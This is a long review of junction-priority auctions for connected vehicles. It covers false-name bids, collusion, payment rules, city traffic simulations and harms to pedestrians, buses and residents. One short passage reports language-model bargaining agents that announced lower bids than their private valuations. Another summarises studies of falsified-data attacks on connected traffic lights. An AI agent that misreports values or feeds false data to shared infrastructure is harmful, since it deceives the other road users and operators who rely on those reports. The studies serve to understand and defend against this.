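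The trick can also give the slots to the wrong bidder. If the pair were worth only 60 cents to the platoon, the rival should get it, but the two false bidders would still win and pay 20 cents.

Yokoo, Sakurai and Matsubara (2002), in *The Effect of False-name Bids in Combinatorial Auctions*, call a bid under an invented identity a false-name bid. In their example, a bidder values each of two goods at 7, and a rival offers 12 for the pair. The bidder pays 12 for both goods if it bids under one name, but only 10 (5 for each good) if it bids under two. They also prove that no auction for combinations of goods can both always pick the best allocation and make honest bidding under one name every bidder's best policy.

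The proof works by contradiction, and the numbers from the platoon example illustrate it. Suppose such an auction exists:

1. Two independent cars each value one slot at 90 cents, and a rival offers 100 for both slots. The two cars should win. A car that valued its slot at 11 cents would also win, since 11 + 90 is more than 100, and the auction cannot charge it more than 11. The car that values its slot at 90 must therefore pay no more than 11 either, or it would claim to be the other kind.
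2. A fleet that values each slot at 90 cents must pay no more than 22 for the pair, or it would enter its cars as two strangers.
3. A fleet that values each slot at 30 cents should lose, because 60 is less than 100. But it can claim to value them at 90, win, and pay at most 22 for a pair worth 60 to it. Honesty is not its best policy, which contradicts the starting assumption.

In *The Lovely but Lonely Vickrey Auction*, Ausubel and Milgrom list false identities among four weaknesses that help explain why sellers rarely use VCG payments for packages of goods. Another is that bidders who should lose can win by colluding. In their example, one company offers $2 billion for a pair of radio licences, and two others would each pay $0.5 billion for one licence. If those two each bid $2 billion, both win and pay nothing. The other two weaknesses are that the seller may earn little or nothing from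 valuable goods and that its revenue can fall when bidders join or raise their bids.

According to Ausubel and Milgrom, all four problems disappear if every bidder regards the goods as substitutes, which means that a higher price for one good never reduces a bidder's demand for another. A single bidder who needs a package can bring the problems back. Every vehicle in Vasirani and Ossowski's auction needs a package of tiles, so VCG payments would have exposed that auction to bidding under false names.

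Yokoo and colleagues show that false names are unprofitable under VCG payments if each extra bidder adds less to the total value when more bidders are already present. *Queueing and Scheduling Problems with Multiple Servers* (Banerjee and Trudeau, 2026) describes the matching property for waiting costs in a queue with one server, where each extra user adds more cost when more users are already present. Together, these results imply that a fleet gains nothing by splitting into several identities in a simple queue, where vehicles cross one at a time. The cost property also holds for several identical servers if each job must run without a break on one of them, as at a row of toll booths.

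An auction that is protected against false names can still be vulnerable to collusion. Yokoo and colleagues give an example with two goods that are substitutes, so a bidder gains nothing by splitting a bid across false names. Two bidders who report honestly each win a good worth 10 and pay 8. If each pretends to have no interest in the other's good, both pay nothing.

Using false names is also risky. Suppose two more cars each bid 85 cents for a different slot. If the platoon bids its true value of 120 cents for both slots, it loses and pays nothing. If it enters as two trucks bidding 90 cents each, it wins both slots but pays 170 cents, 50 more than they are worth to it. The trick is safest for an owner that knows roughly who else is bidding, such as a fleet with cars in the neighbouring lanes.

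### Refunds for cars that do not exist

Refunds make extra identities more attractive, because an identity can collect money without crossing the junction. Suppose the manager shares the 10 cents collected from A and B equally among all the cars. Suppose also that C's owner invents seven more cars that report no delay cost. These cars go to the back of the queue and add nothing to anyone's payment, but the owner now collects eight of the ten shares, or 8 cents instead of 3.33.

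The refund that removed the three cars' incentive to misreport also fails when an owner can invent cars. Mitra and Mutuswami give a version of it for larger queues, in which each car's refund still depends only on what the others report. If C's owner invents one car that reports a delay cost of zero, the formula gives C 3 cents and the invented car 5 cents. The owner gets 8 cents instead of 6, while A pays 7 cents instead of 6 and B pays 1 cent instead of nothing.

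The scheme in *Pay for intersection priority*, where winners pay losers, has the same weakness. Lin and Jabari's stopped car lost out because of the traffic behind it, but an invented car doesn't have to delay its owner's other vehicles. If an invented car, with no passenger to delay, appeared ahead of A in the current order and claimed a delay cost of 3 cents a second, A would pay it 4 cents to swap places.

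These tricks depend on a manager that accepts a message as proof that a vehicle exists, as Dresner and Stone's does. A camera or a sensor loop in the road would expose an invented car, but not a real car registered under a false owner.

### Meeting once and meeting every day

Strangers have little reason to keep a promise to collude. If B lowers its report and A drives off without sharing the saving, B may never meet A again. Cars that meet often can trade favours, with B helping A today and A helping B when B is in a hurry.

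Such a deal lasts if breaking it gains less now than it loses later. Let G be the one-off gain from breaking the deal, and L the average loss at each later meeting once the deal has ended. Let δ, a number between 0 and 1, be the weight a principal gives to the next meeting compared with the present one. It combines the chance that the two will meet again with any preference for money now over money later. If a breach ends the deal for good, the later losses add up to δL + δ²L + δ³L and so on, which equals L × δ/(1 − δ). The deal therefore holds if

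δ ≥ G/(G + L).

Suppose that two taxis from different firms keep meeting in the positions of A and B, and that each is equally likely to be the one in the greater hurry. The favour has a small cost, because a car with a delay cost of 2 cents a second might arrive and overtake a taxi that has reported 1.1, which would cost the taxi's passenger 6 cents. If this happens one time in six, the favour costs 1 cent on average, so G is 1. Each taxi saves 3.8 cents in half of the meetings and loses 1 cent in the other half, so L is 1.4. The deal holds if δ is at least 0.42.

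Two commuters with a one-in-a-hundred chance of meeting again have a δ of at most 0.01, so they will not keep such a deal, but two taxi firms whose cars meet every few minutes could have a δ of 0.99. The firms can also check on each other, because anyone who can guess C's report can work out B's from A's bill. A pays about 4 cents if B has kept its promise and 8 cents if it has not.

Cars carrying strangers may still collude if they run the same bidding software. The software's maker could program it to bid low whenever it detects another copy of itself, and the copies would meet constantly. Bidding programs may also learn to keep bids low without any agreement or message, which is called tacit collusion.

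### First-price and second-price cartels

The payment rule affects how tempting it is to cheat on a cartel. Suppose a slot is worth 50 cents to each of two cars, and the operator will not sell it for less than 10 cents. The cars agree to toss a coin before each auction, and the loser stays out.

Under a second-price rule, the winner of the toss bids its full 50 cents and pays 10. If the other car breaks its promise, it has to bid more than 50 to win, and then pays 50 for a slot worth 50. It gains nothing, so G is zero and the deal holds however impatient the two cars are.

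Under pay-as-bid, the winner of the toss has to bid close to 10 cents to benefit from the deal. The other car can then bid 11 and take a slot worth 50, so G is about 40 cents. If the deal collapses and the two cars bid the price up to 50, each loses an average gain of 20 cents per meeting. The cartel survives only if δ is at least 40/60, or about 0.67. Pay-as-bid would prevent the cartel among strangers but not between two large fleets.

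*Bidder collusion* (2006), by Marshall and Marx, reaches the same ranking in a more general model where the cartel need not include every bidder. A cartel that cannot control its members' bids can end all competition among them at a second-price auction but not at a first-price one. A cartel that can control the bids succeeds at both. False names then help honest participants a little, because they make collusion at first-price auctions less profitable.

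Designers therefore have to weigh misreporting by single cars, which pay-as-bid encourages, against cartels, which second-price and VCG rules make easier to maintain. For a junction used mostly by private cars, individual misreporting looks like the greater danger. If two companies run most of the traffic, the case for VCG payments is much weaker.

### What the remedies give up

Verifying identity is the most direct defence against false names. Yokoo and colleagues considered it almost impossible to identify each participant in an internet auction, where a new e-mail address costs almost nothing. Vehicles have number plates and registered keepers, so a road authority can identify participants more easily. But a company can register each car to a different subsidiary, or bid on behalf of cars that belong to their drivers. A vehicle register may therefore not show who controls the reports,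 which is what the manager needs to know. Verifying identity also creates a record of who travelled where, and it does not stop separate owners from colluding.

Fleet-level bids deal with common ownership, and a design by the computer scientists Chen and Micali extends the idea to cartels. Bidders declare whom they are colluding with, and the price depends only on bids from outside the winning group. In *Is Collusion-Proof Procurement Expensive?*, Aryal and Gabrielli (2015) estimated what this design would have cost for California's highway construction contracts from 2002 to 2008, which went to the lowest bidder. Of 413 bidders, 15 failed a test of whether their bidding patterns fit honest competition, and only 4 did under a stricter reading. Paying the suspected colluders enough to reveal themselves would have raised construction spending by 1.6% to 5%, or 2.08% to 6.5% including the economic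 cost of the extra taxes.

Aryal and Gabrielli call that price reasonable, given that nobody knows how much undetected collusion costs. They accept that it may be hard to justify rewarding cartels and promising never to use their declarations in court. The design also assumes that members of a group maximise their joint profit. If A, B and C declared themselves a single group, they would pay nothing, and each passenger's agent could exaggerate its delay cost for free.

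Core-selecting payments can remove the gain from bidding under false names without requiring the auctioneer to verify identities. Payments are in the core if no group of bidders could offer the seller a better deal than its current one. In the platoon example, the rival would pay 100 cents for the two slots, so the winners must pay at least 100 cents between them whether they are one bidder or two, and a bidder gains nothing by using false names. *Designing Coalition-Proof Reverse Auctions over Continuous Goods* (Karaca, Sessa and colleagues, 2018) applies the same principle to electricity markets. In one of its examples, a grid operator using VCG payments could pay two colluding suppliers $1,200 for power that a rival had offered for $600. With core payments, the operator would pay them no more than $600.

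The drawback is that a car acting alone can now gain by misreporting its value. Suppose two independent cars value the two slots at 90 cents each, win them, and split the 100 cents equally. If one car reports a value of 20 cents instead, the pair still outbids the rival, and that car pays at most 20 cents instead of 50. If both cars do this, their bids add up to 40 cents and the rival wins, although the slots are worth 180 cents to the two cars together.

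Karaca and colleagues choose the core payments that leave bidders the least to gain from manipulation. Britain and Switzerland have used variants of this approach to sell radio spectrum. The payments are hard to compute when there are many participants, which is a bigger problem at a junction than in a spectrum sale that lasts for weeks.

Core payments would not stop the deal between A and B either. The core requires A and B together to pay at least 4 cents, which is the harm they do to C, and they already pay 6.2 cents even when B lies. The requirement protects outsiders who made a better offer, but it does not protect the operator when winning bidders stop competing with each other.

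A reserve price, the lowest price at which the operator will sell, limits how much a cartel can gain. *Legal and ethical implications of applications based on agreement technologies* (2024) describes a junction auction in which each manager publishes a reserve price and raises it as demand grows, with no upper limit. If the operator in the coin-toss example raised its reserve from 10 cents to 40, the cartel's gain from each slot would fall from 40 cents to 10. But a passenger who values the slot at 30 cents would then have to wait even if the junction were empty. The higher reserve also wouldn't make the cartel less stable, because the gain from cheating and the loss from ending the deal shrink in the same proportion. The threshold for δ under pay-as-bid therefore stays at 0.67.

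At the extreme, the operator could set a fixed price and ignore the bids. Hagen (2023) proves that a buyer of identical units must do this for its mechanism to be safe against sellers who can trade both money and units among themselves. Similarly, a cartel could not influence a fixed toll at a junction, but the manager could not use the toll to tell which of several paying cars is in the greatest hurry.

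A random draw can also replace the bids. *Proportional scheduling, split-proofness, and merge-proofness* (Moulin, 2008) analyses a rule that draws the job to be served last, with probabilities proportional to the jobs' lengths, and then repeats the draw among the rest. Suppose that a platoon needs 6 seconds and a car needs 2. The platoon goes last with probability 3/4. If it splits into three 2-second vehicles, the probability that one of them goes last is still 3/4, so splitting gains nothing. However, the draw causes 3 seconds of waiting on average, compared with 2 if the car always went first.

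### How much of this comes from research on vehicles

Very little of this work is about vehicles. Yokoo and colleagues were concerned with internet auctions, and Ausubel and Milgrom drew their examples from radio licences. The queueing results of Moulin and of Mitra and Mutuswami are abstract, though they closely fit a junction where vehicles cross one at a time. Research on junction auctions has concentrated on individual bidders. A table in *Online Incentive-Compatible Mechanisms for Traffic Intersection Auctions* compares seven designs by incentive compatibility, fairness, efficiency and use of capacity, but not by resistance to collusion.

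False names should be less of a problem on roads than online, because a car is harder to invent than an e-mail address. Collusion should be easier to sustain than in radio licence sales, because road auctions give two fleets far more chances to return favours and punish a broken promise. A government may sell licences once in several years, whereas a junction auction that closes every two seconds runs 43,200 times a day.

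## Traffic simulations: delay, starvation and false data

Theories of junction auctions usually deal with a few cars competing for one or two slots. Simulations add queues, turning lanes, late arrivals and whole cities of connected junctions. In most simulations, every car follows a bidding rule that the researchers chose, so the results show how much giving some cars priority delays other road users when nobody tries to cheat.

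### What high bidders cost everyone else

In their 2012 article, Vasirani and Ossowski simulated a single junction with four approach roads. Each run lasted 30 minutes and included 29 to 832 vehicles. Most cars made bids that averaged 100 cents. The researchers added test cars with budgets of 10 to 10,000 cents, had each bid its whole budget, and recorded its delay.

Raising a bid from 100 to 150 cents shortened the delay noticeably, but increases above 1,000 cents had very little effect. A car in heavy traffic still had to get through the traffic ahead, and it often had to bid again because its estimated arrival time had changed. It could then lose to different rivals even if it had won the previous auction.

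In light traffic, the auction produced about the same average delay as first come, first served. As traffic grew, the auction's average delay became clearly higher, and the manager refused up to four times as many requests. If one car bids 150 cents and its path crosses those of three cars that bid 40 cents each and do not obstruct one another, the auction admits the single car because its bid exceeds their combined 120 cents. Three cars then wait instead of one.

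The manager's shortcut for picking winners within a second accounts for little of this. Even in the heaviest traffic, the shortcut had a 96% chance of finding a set of bids worth at least 95% of the best set found in a search 100 times as long.

Holding up three cars for one may be worthwhile if the bids reflect how much delay matters to each passenger. Average delay is not enough to judge this, because it counts a minute lost by a shopper the same as a minute lost by someone about to miss a flight.

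### Stuck behind another car

Dresner and Stone's rule, which Vasirani and Ossowski kept, bars requests from cars behind one that has been refused a reservation. A high bid therefore doesn't help a car if the car in front has no reservation, and a car that has stopped at the edge of the junction becomes the only bidder in its lane. Vasirani and Ossowski say that this guarantees that no car is refused for ever. But the rule applies to each lane separately, so it does not seem to stop richer cars in other lanes from repeatedly outbidding the stopped car.

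Carlino and colleagues let cars add money to the bid of the car in front. They point out that a car that does this may waste its money, because new arrivals in other lanes can keep outbidding it once it reaches the front. To avoid this risk, the "fair" wallet used in the main simulations never pays for a car ahead.

A more recent design, *GAMEOPT+* (Suriyarachchi, Chandra and colleagues, 2024), makes the transfer automatic. It adapts the sponsored-search auction, which search engines use to sell advertising positions. The highest bidder gets the best position, the next-highest the second best, and so on. At a junction, the positions are places in the crossing order.

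A car with a high bid hands over part of it to a car with a low bid in front. Suppose the front car has a bid of 2, the car behind it has 8, and a rival in another lane has 4. Without a transfer, the rival crosses first and both cars wait. If the second car transfers 3, both cars have 5 and can cross before the rival. The second car benefits if moving up is worth more to it than the part of the bid it gives away.

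In simulations with 2,000 to 10,000 vehicles an hour, this design raised the number of vehicles served by at least 25% and cut travel time by at least 70%, compared with traffic lights, stop signs and other auctions. However, a formula generated the bids from each car's distance and time from the junction, its waiting time, and a score for the driver's assertiveness, using weights set by the central controller.

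Suriyarachchi and colleagues describe the auction as incentive-compatible, but the "payment" in their model represents the risk of moving at a given turn, and no money changes hands. If owners could choose their own assertiveness scores, nothing obvious would stop them from choosing the maximum. An owner might also benefit from a low score, because an impatient car behind would make up the rest of the bid. The simulations did not test either strategy.

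### Starvation and system bids

Low bidders can wait indefinitely if higher bidders keep arriving, a problem known as starvation. For example, a car waiting to turn left across a steady stream of cars with wealthier owners may never win an auction.

To prevent this, Carlino and colleagues added "system bids", in which the junction's own software multiplies the bids of certain cars. One multiplier equals the number of seconds a car has been stalled. Others favour cars that are leaving a full road, heading for an emptier one, ready to enter the junction, or able to cross at the same time as cars already admitted. The last of these is meant instead for cases where two groups of cars bid similar amounts and the winner could alternate between them, which would make the junction work no better than a stop sign.

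The software also adds 1 cent to any bid it multiplies, because multiplying zero would have no effect. If no other multiplier applies, a car that bids nothing and has been stalled for 60 seconds is treated as bidding 60 cents. It would beat a newly arrived car that bids 50 cents, and it would pay nothing.

This helps a passenger who cannot afford to bid, but it also helps one who would rather wait a minute than pay. Free-riding means choosing not to pay and relying on other people's money or the system's protection. Suriyarachchi and colleagues cite the 2013 paper by Carlino and colleagues as showing that a bonus for waiting does not affect incentive compatibility, but the paper contains no proof of this. Its simulations also provide little evidence about free-riding, because budgets were spread evenly from 0 to 500 cents. If budgets were in whole cents, only about 60 of the 30,000 drivers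 had nothing to spend.

### Four cities, four results

Carlino and colleagues simulated traffic on street maps of Austin, Baton Rouge, San Francisco and Seattle. In each city, 10,000 drivers an hour set off on trips between random points, for three hours. Small junctions had stop signs, large ones had traffic lights, and junctions between a minor and a major road used reservations. The researchers ran auctions at all three types of junction and repeated each test with three sets of drivers.

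The table gives the average trip time in seconds. Under "equal bids", every driver always bids the same amount, so the number of cars decides the winner.

| City | First come, first served | Equal bids | Auction | Equal bids plus system bids | Auction plus system bids |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Austin | 4,846 | 4,805 | 4,647 | 4,696 | 4,337 |
| Baton Rouge | 1,599 | 1,752 | 1,821 | 1,240 | 1,236 |
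| San Francisco | 1,883 | 1,878 | 1,596 | 1,593 | 1,573 |
| Seattle | 4,713 | 2,926 | 2,666 | 3,599 | 3,488 |

Compared with first come, first served, the plain auction cut the average trip time by 43% in Seattle but raised it by 14% in Baton Rouge. With system bids, the auction's average trip time in Baton Rouge was 23% lower than under first come, first served, but in Seattle the system bids added back 822 of the 2,047 seconds that the plain auction had saved.

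Most of Seattle's improvement came from equal bids, which saved 1,787 seconds. Letting drivers bid different amounts saved only 260 more. One likely reason is that the traffic lights in the first-come, first-served version ran through their phases in a fixed order, while equal bids made them respond to the number of cars waiting. But in San Francisco, equal bids made almost no difference, and the auction saved nearly five minutes.

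The paper also gives averages that weight each driver's time by budget, which comes closer to measuring how much the delay mattered to drivers. By this measure, the auction was still slower in Baton Rouge, at 1,799 seconds against 1,608. In Seattle, the weighted average was 169 seconds below the ordinary one, so drivers with larger budgets got through faster. System bids narrowed that gap to 91 seconds.

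Carlino and colleagues do not explain why the cities differ. They set the multipliers by hand and say that firmer conclusions would need better settings and more trials. A city considering such an auction could not safely rely on another city's results.

### Bidding for a green light

In a traffic-light auction, cars bid for a phase, which is a set of movements that get a green light together. *Policy-oriented Multimodal Auction-based Traffic Signal Control through Connected Vehicles* (Roocroft and Rinaldi, 2025) tested an auction in which the phase with the highest total bid wins, and its users together pay the total bid of the next-highest phase. The test used a model of a junction in Bordeaux, with traffic counts from April 2024. About 2,200 vehicles, 10 to 12% of them bicycles, passed through in each peak hour.

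The distance from the junction at which road users could start to bid had a large effect on delays. When cyclists could bid only within about 2 metres, so few of them could bid at once that they almost never won. Their delays rose far above those under fixed-time lights, and they were hardly better off than people who cannot bid at all. As the distance rose from 5 to 50 metres, average delay for all traffic fell from around 150 seconds per kilometre to just under 100, while the average payment rose only from about 1 euro cent to 3.

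The researchers also tried multiplying cyclists' bids, which shortened delays for cyclists and lengthened them for motor vehicles. They warn that this might weaken the incentive to bid honestly, but leave that question to later work. The system measures each vehicle's waiting time itself to prevent vehicles from misreporting it.

The value of time still comes from the user, and a second-price rule between phases does not ensure that each user reports it honestly. Suppose ten cars in a queue each bid 2 cents for the same green light, and the next-highest phase has bids totaling 12 cents. Each car pays 1.2 cents. If one car bids nothing, its phase still wins by 18 cents to 12, and the other nine pay 1.33 cents each. Every car has the same incentive to bid nothing, but if five do, the phase loses.

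Even when an auction works properly, a vehicle cannot always buy passage. *Metering traffic flows for perimeter control through auction-based signalling using connected vehicles* describes a related design in which the manager limits how many vehicles may enter a congested area. If the limit is 250 vehicles an hour, for example, then after about 20 have entered in a five-minute period, the rest cannot bid until the next period begins. Under most of the limits tested, the queue grew towards the 40 or so vehicles that the road could hold, and passengers in a hurry had no advantage over others in that queue.

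### Fairness without bids

Other researchers measure fairness by whether vehicles cross in the order they arrived. Ghori, Adil and colleagues (2025), in *Intervention Strategies for Fairness and Efficiency at Autonomous Single-Intersection Traffic Flows*, simulated two single-lane roads that cross at right angles. A central computer controlled every vehicle within a set distance of the junction. The researchers counted reversals, cases where a vehicle crossed earlier or later than its place in the order of arrival.

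With a distance of 100 metres and the heaviest traffic tested, 577 reversals occurred when the computer was free to reorder vehicles. Penalising reversals cut the number to 261 but raised total delay from 305 to 329 seconds, because reordering had allowed the computer to gather vehicles into tight groups that crossed together. The 8% increase in delay is modest, since all the vehicles in the simulation shared the extra 24 seconds.

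Auctions are unfair by this standard because they are meant to let some vehicles go before others that arrived earlier. *Fair and Safe* (2025) uses a broader standard. Its controller scores each vehicle on factors that include its waiting time and how its treatment compares with that of the others, then gives the right of way to the vehicle with the highest score.

Passengers do not report how much delay matters to them in either design, so nobody can exaggerate it, but the controller also cannot help a passenger who has a good reason to hurry. *LIDSA* (2026) proposes to replace reservations with a system that accounts for each vehicle's intent and priority. If the vehicles supply that information, the incentive to exaggerate returns, with no payment to restrain it.

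### Shifting timestamps instead of charging tolls

A better crossing order can only partly relieve an overloaded junction, and it may help more to send some of the traffic another way. Vasirani and Ossowski proposed raising prices on busy approaches so that drivers would choose other routes. Kosay and colleagues try to do this without money, by having a planner change the timestamps on some vehicles' requests before they reach the intersection manager. A vehicle with a later timestamp tends to cross later, so drivers learn to avoid the routes that the planner penalises.

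Their smallest example has three routes. The middle route shares one congested road with each of the other two, so every car on it slows traffic on both. Without intervention, 17% of the traffic takes the middle route, and the average cost of a trip is 2 units. The planner then delays requests from middle-route cars at both of the junctions they pass. All of these cars switch to the other routes, so none incurs the delay, and the average cost falls to 1.87 units, the lowest possible.

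They then tested the method on a standard model of the road network in Sioux Falls, South Dakota, which has 24 junctions and 76 road links, and used detailed traffic simulations to estimate the delay at each junction. Trips took 8.04 million minutes in total when drivers chose the routes that suited them best, compared with 7.75 million under the best possible assignment of routes.

Timestamp shifts of up to 2 minutes at each junction reduced total travel time to 7.84 million minutes, which closed 71.1% of the gap. Shifts of up to 30 seconds closed 51.3%. Because the gap was small to begin with, total travel time fell by only about 2.5% with the larger shifts and about 1.9% with the smaller ones.

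In this model, drivers choose their routes selfishly but report them honestly. The planner can work out where a car has been from its earlier requests, but it has to rely on the car's own report of where it is going. A car could claim to be taking a favoured route, receive better treatment at the next junction, and then turn off. Kosay and colleagues allow for a version in which the shifts depend only on the route the planner has already observed. That would make this lie pointless, but the planner could no longer treat cars differently before their routes separate. A car that could falsify its own timestamp might also cancel out the penalty.

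### Fixed bidding rules

None of the auction simulations described so far lets a car search for a more profitable bid. Vasirani and Ossowski's test cars bid everything they had. Suriyarachchi and colleagues calculated the bids with a formula, and Roocroft and Rinaldi assumed that each user's value of time was known. Carlino and colleagues acknowledge that agents in a real market would "attempt to strategize" and that a single wallet design does not give enough variety.

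Their own results suggest that the choice of bidding program affects trip times even when neither program is designed to exploit the auction. In one version of the test, they replaced the fair wallet with a static one, which bids the same amount throughout the trip. Without system bids, the average trip in San Francisco took 1,596 seconds with the fair wallet and 1,843 with the static one. In Baton Rouge, the fair wallet was slower, at 1,821 seconds against 1,652. In both cities, the average trip took at least 10% longer with the slower wallet.

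Vasirani and Ossowski mention that a car could start with a low bid and raise it only after a refusal. Their ban on lowering a bid does not prevent this. A new auction starts about every two seconds, so a car that is still some way from the junction could try several prices before it arrives. Vasirani and Ossowski were concerned mainly about the extra messages and did not simulate cars that bid this way, although the strategy would be easy to test.

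*Online Incentive-Compatible Mechanisms for Traffic Intersection Auctions* and Lin and Jabari's work on payments between vehicles, both described earlier, simulated auctions to compare honest and false reports of the value of time. But the researchers chose the false values in advance, and the cars did not learn from experience which false reports worked.

Agents built on language models can announce less than their private bids without following a fixed rule. In *Sharing the Road* (2026), an agent bargaining over road space for human-driven vehicles set a private bid of 0.40 but announced 0.30. An agent in *Understanding LLM-Based Bargaining of Driving Agents in Mixed-Autonomy Traffic* (2026) set 0.55 and announced 0.45.

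### False data in connected traffic lights

The clearest simulated evidence of harm from false reports comes from traffic lights that use data from connected vehicles to set the length of each green phase. These systems do not hold auctions, so a vehicle pays nothing for a report that gets it more green time.

Huang, Wong and colleagues (2020), in *Impact Evaluation of Falsified Data Attacks*, simulated five hours of traffic at one junction controlled by a system called I-SIG. The attacker did not know how the system worked and wanted to disrupt it as much as possible. Total delay rose by 19% when each attack used a single false vehicle trajectory to distort the estimated arrival times, and by 23% when each attack used up to ten false trajectories to inflate the number of approaching vehicles. An attack took place every time the system planned its lights, and an occasional false report would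 presumably do less harm.

The attacker had no car waiting to cross, so this was sabotage. *Attacking Deep Reinforcement Learning-Based Traffic Signal Control Systems with Colluding Vehicles* (Qu, Tang and Ma, 2021) studied false reports that benefit the vehicles sending them. A small group of vehicles learned by trial and error to mislead traffic lights without access to their control program, and significantly reduced the group's total travel time.

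The benefit shrank as more vehicles joined the group. Qu and colleagues point out that members compete when they reach the same junction and need different lights to turn green. A taxi company with cars on every approach would have the same problem, because a false report that helped one of its cars could keep another at a red light.

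## Models and legal analysis: people outside the auction

An auction can give every bidder a reason to report honestly, put the bidders in the best order, and still harm people who cannot bid. Under VCG, each car pays only for the delay it causes other bidders, so it pays nothing for delaying anyone else.

Suppose a bus arrives at the junction where cars A, B and C are waiting. As before, each crossing takes 2 seconds, and delay costs the cars 5, 3 and 1 cents a second respectively. The bus carries 30 passengers whose time is worth 0.2 cents a second each, or 6 cents a second in total. It has no transponder, the radio device needed to send a bid, so the intersection manager lets it through only when no bidders are left.

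The cars cross in the order A, B, C, and waiting costs their passengers 10 cents. The bus waits 6 seconds, which costs its passengers 36 cents, so the total cost is 46 cents. If the bus had crossed first, waiting would have cost its passengers nothing and the cars' passengers 28 cents (10 for A, 12 for B and 6 for C).

The auction has worked by its own standards, but each car that goes ahead of the bus costs the bus passengers 12 cents in delay. Going ahead saves even car A only 10 cents. Car C goes ahead for free, but none of the cars would choose to go ahead if they had to pay for the passengers' delay.

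### Drivers of ordinary cars

*Unsignalized Intersection Management Strategy for Mixed Autonomy Traffic Streams* (2022) reports that its strategy cut average travel times by 5% to 65% compared with two other control methods, depending on the traffic, at a junction shared by human drivers and self-driving cars. But the average for all vehicles can fall even if human drivers' travel times rise.

Models of route choice give more detailed evidence of such losses. The self-driving cars in these models learn which roads are fastest, but they do not bid or report anything. Delays to other people count against the cars only if the researchers add a penalty.

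Akman, Psarou and colleagues (2025), in *Impact of Collective Behaviors of Autonomous Vehicles on Urban Traffic Dynamics*, simulated 1,200 drivers in Csömör, a small town in Hungary. The drivers spent about 1,000 simulated days learning which of three routes suited them. The researchers then replaced 377 of them with self-driving cars, each of which learned by trial and error to shorten its own trip. Travel times fell by 4.57% for the self-driving cars and rose by 0.70% for the remaining human drivers. On a 20-minute trip, a self-driving car would save 55 seconds and a human driver would lose about 8. The self-driving cars had filled the best routes, and some human drivers had moved to worse ones.

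When the researchers rewarded the cars for delaying human drivers, the humans' trips became 5.43% longer, but the cars' own trips became 36.29% longer. In this model, sabotage would greatly slow the owner's own fleet, while ordinary self-interest benefits the owner and does a little harm to others.

In *Collective Autonomous Vehicle Routing Needs Social Awareness for Coexistence with Human Drivers*, Psarou, Rams and colleagues (2026) tested penalising self-driving cars for the delay they cause. They modelled 1,035 vehicles in the German city of Ingolstadt, 40% of them self-driving. To measure the delay each self-driving car caused, they reran the day's traffic without it. They then subtracted a tenth of that delay from the score the car was learning to maximise. This cut the human drivers' loss from 1.66% to 1.06% and raised the average gain for all vehicles from 0.50% to 0.88%, while the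 self-driving cars' own gain barely changed.

In theory, each car should be penalized for the full delay it causes. But when the researchers raised the penalty from a tenth of the delay to a fifth, the human drivers gained only another 0.1 percentage points and the self-driving cars lost 1.3. Estimates of one car's effect on a thousand others may be too noisy for the cars to learn from. The human drivers also kept their old routing habits after the self-driving cars arrived, so the results don't show how they might adapt.

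An owner might have a reason to switch the penalty off. When Psarou and colleagues applied it only to the tenth of self-driving cars with the most influence on traffic, those cars' trips became 0.18% longer, while the other self-driving cars' trips became 4.21% shorter. Part of that gap may come from differences between the trips, because the trips of a randomly chosen tenth became 3.45% shorter, close to the 3.78% for the rest.

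A company with many cars has more reason to limit congestion, because more of the delay falls on its own vehicles. Jamróz, Akman and colleagues (2024), in *Social impact of CAVs*, modelled 1,000 drivers choosing between two routes, with a central operator controlling some of the cars. A small selfish fleet gained at the human drivers' expense. When the fleet made up a large share of the traffic, both groups' trips became shorter and the human drivers gained more, although travel times became less equal.

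Human drivers can also lose out because self-driving cars make errors. Psarou, Akman and colleagues (2025), in *Autonomous Vehicles Using Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning for Routing Decisions Can Harm Urban Traffic*, simulated 22 vehicles on a network of two roads. All the drivers had settled on the better road, and their trips averaged 53.1 seconds. After self-driving cars replaced 10 of them, the remaining human drivers' average rose above 66 seconds with five of the seven learning methods tested. The self-driving cars did no better, because they had failed to learn that everyone should stay on the same road.

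Nobody gained from this, so it was a coordination failure rather than manipulation. A penalty for delay may help here too. In *Autonomous vehicles need social awareness to find optima in multi-agent reinforcement learning* (2025), a similar penalty on a two-road network shortened average trips for both groups.

### Pedestrians, cyclists and bus passengers

When a traffic light stops the cars on one road, pedestrians can cross that road alongside the traffic on the other. Niels, Bogenberger and colleagues (2024) point out in *Optimization-Based Intersection Control for Connected Automated Vehicles and Pedestrians* that a reservation junction has no such phase. Pedestrians get no time to cross unless somebody requests space for them.

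*Integrated Intersection Management for Connected, Automated Vehicles, and Bicyclists* (Niels et al., 2020) notes that most studies assume all traffic is connected and leave out road users who are not.

Intersection models can include pedestrians and cyclists. *Optimization-Based Autonomous Intersection Management* (2024), also by Niels and co-authors, describes a simulation of a real junction in Munich during the morning peak. Sensors detected pedestrians and cyclists, and a central controller chose the crossing times that minimised total delay. Each second of bus delay counted 30 times as much as a second of car delay. No pedestrian could wait more than 40 seconds, and no cyclist more than 10 seconds beyond the expected arrival time.

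Delays for cars, lorries and buses were more than 70% lower than with the existing traffic lights, while delays for pedestrians and cyclists stayed about the same. The share of cyclists who got through without stopping rose from about 49% to between 64% and 75%. The researchers had to estimate the numbers of pedestrians and cyclists from neighbouring junctions and 15-minute counts, and they assumed that every motor vehicle was automated.

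Pedestrians need enough time to cross as well as short waits. Naderian (2024) notes that some people with disabilities walk more slowly and need longer to cross. An operator that sells a junction's time cannot sell the extra seconds it gives these pedestrians.

Pedestrians do have one advantage over bidders, because a self-driving vehicle must stop for anyone who steps out in front of it. *Empowering Autonomous Shuttles with Next-Generation Infrastructure* (2024) reports a trial of a crossing that gave priority to an automated shuttle. Pedestrians could cross at once 94.6% of the time, but some ignored the red light and held the shuttle up. The trial is weak evidence about busy junctions, where a steady stream of vehicles would keep the pedestrian light red for much longer. More people would be tempted to step out, and the vehicles that had paid for passage would have to wait.

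### Residents of other streets

People who never use the junction can be harmed if higher prices or shifted timestamps send traffic down their street. Kosay and colleagues designed a planner to minimise the total time that drivers spend on roads and at junctions. It does not account for noise, exhaust fumes or danger to children on the new routes.

A city would also need to know which streets received the extra cars. Residents of those streets have no vehicle at the junction and no delay to report, so even an auction open to every road user would leave out the harm to them.

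### Public roads, privacy and liability

*Legal and ethical implications of applications based on agreement technologies*, by José-Antonio Santos and colleagues at Rey Juan Carlos University in Madrid, tests Vasirani and Ossowski's auction against Spanish and European law. (Ossowski is one of the co-authors.)

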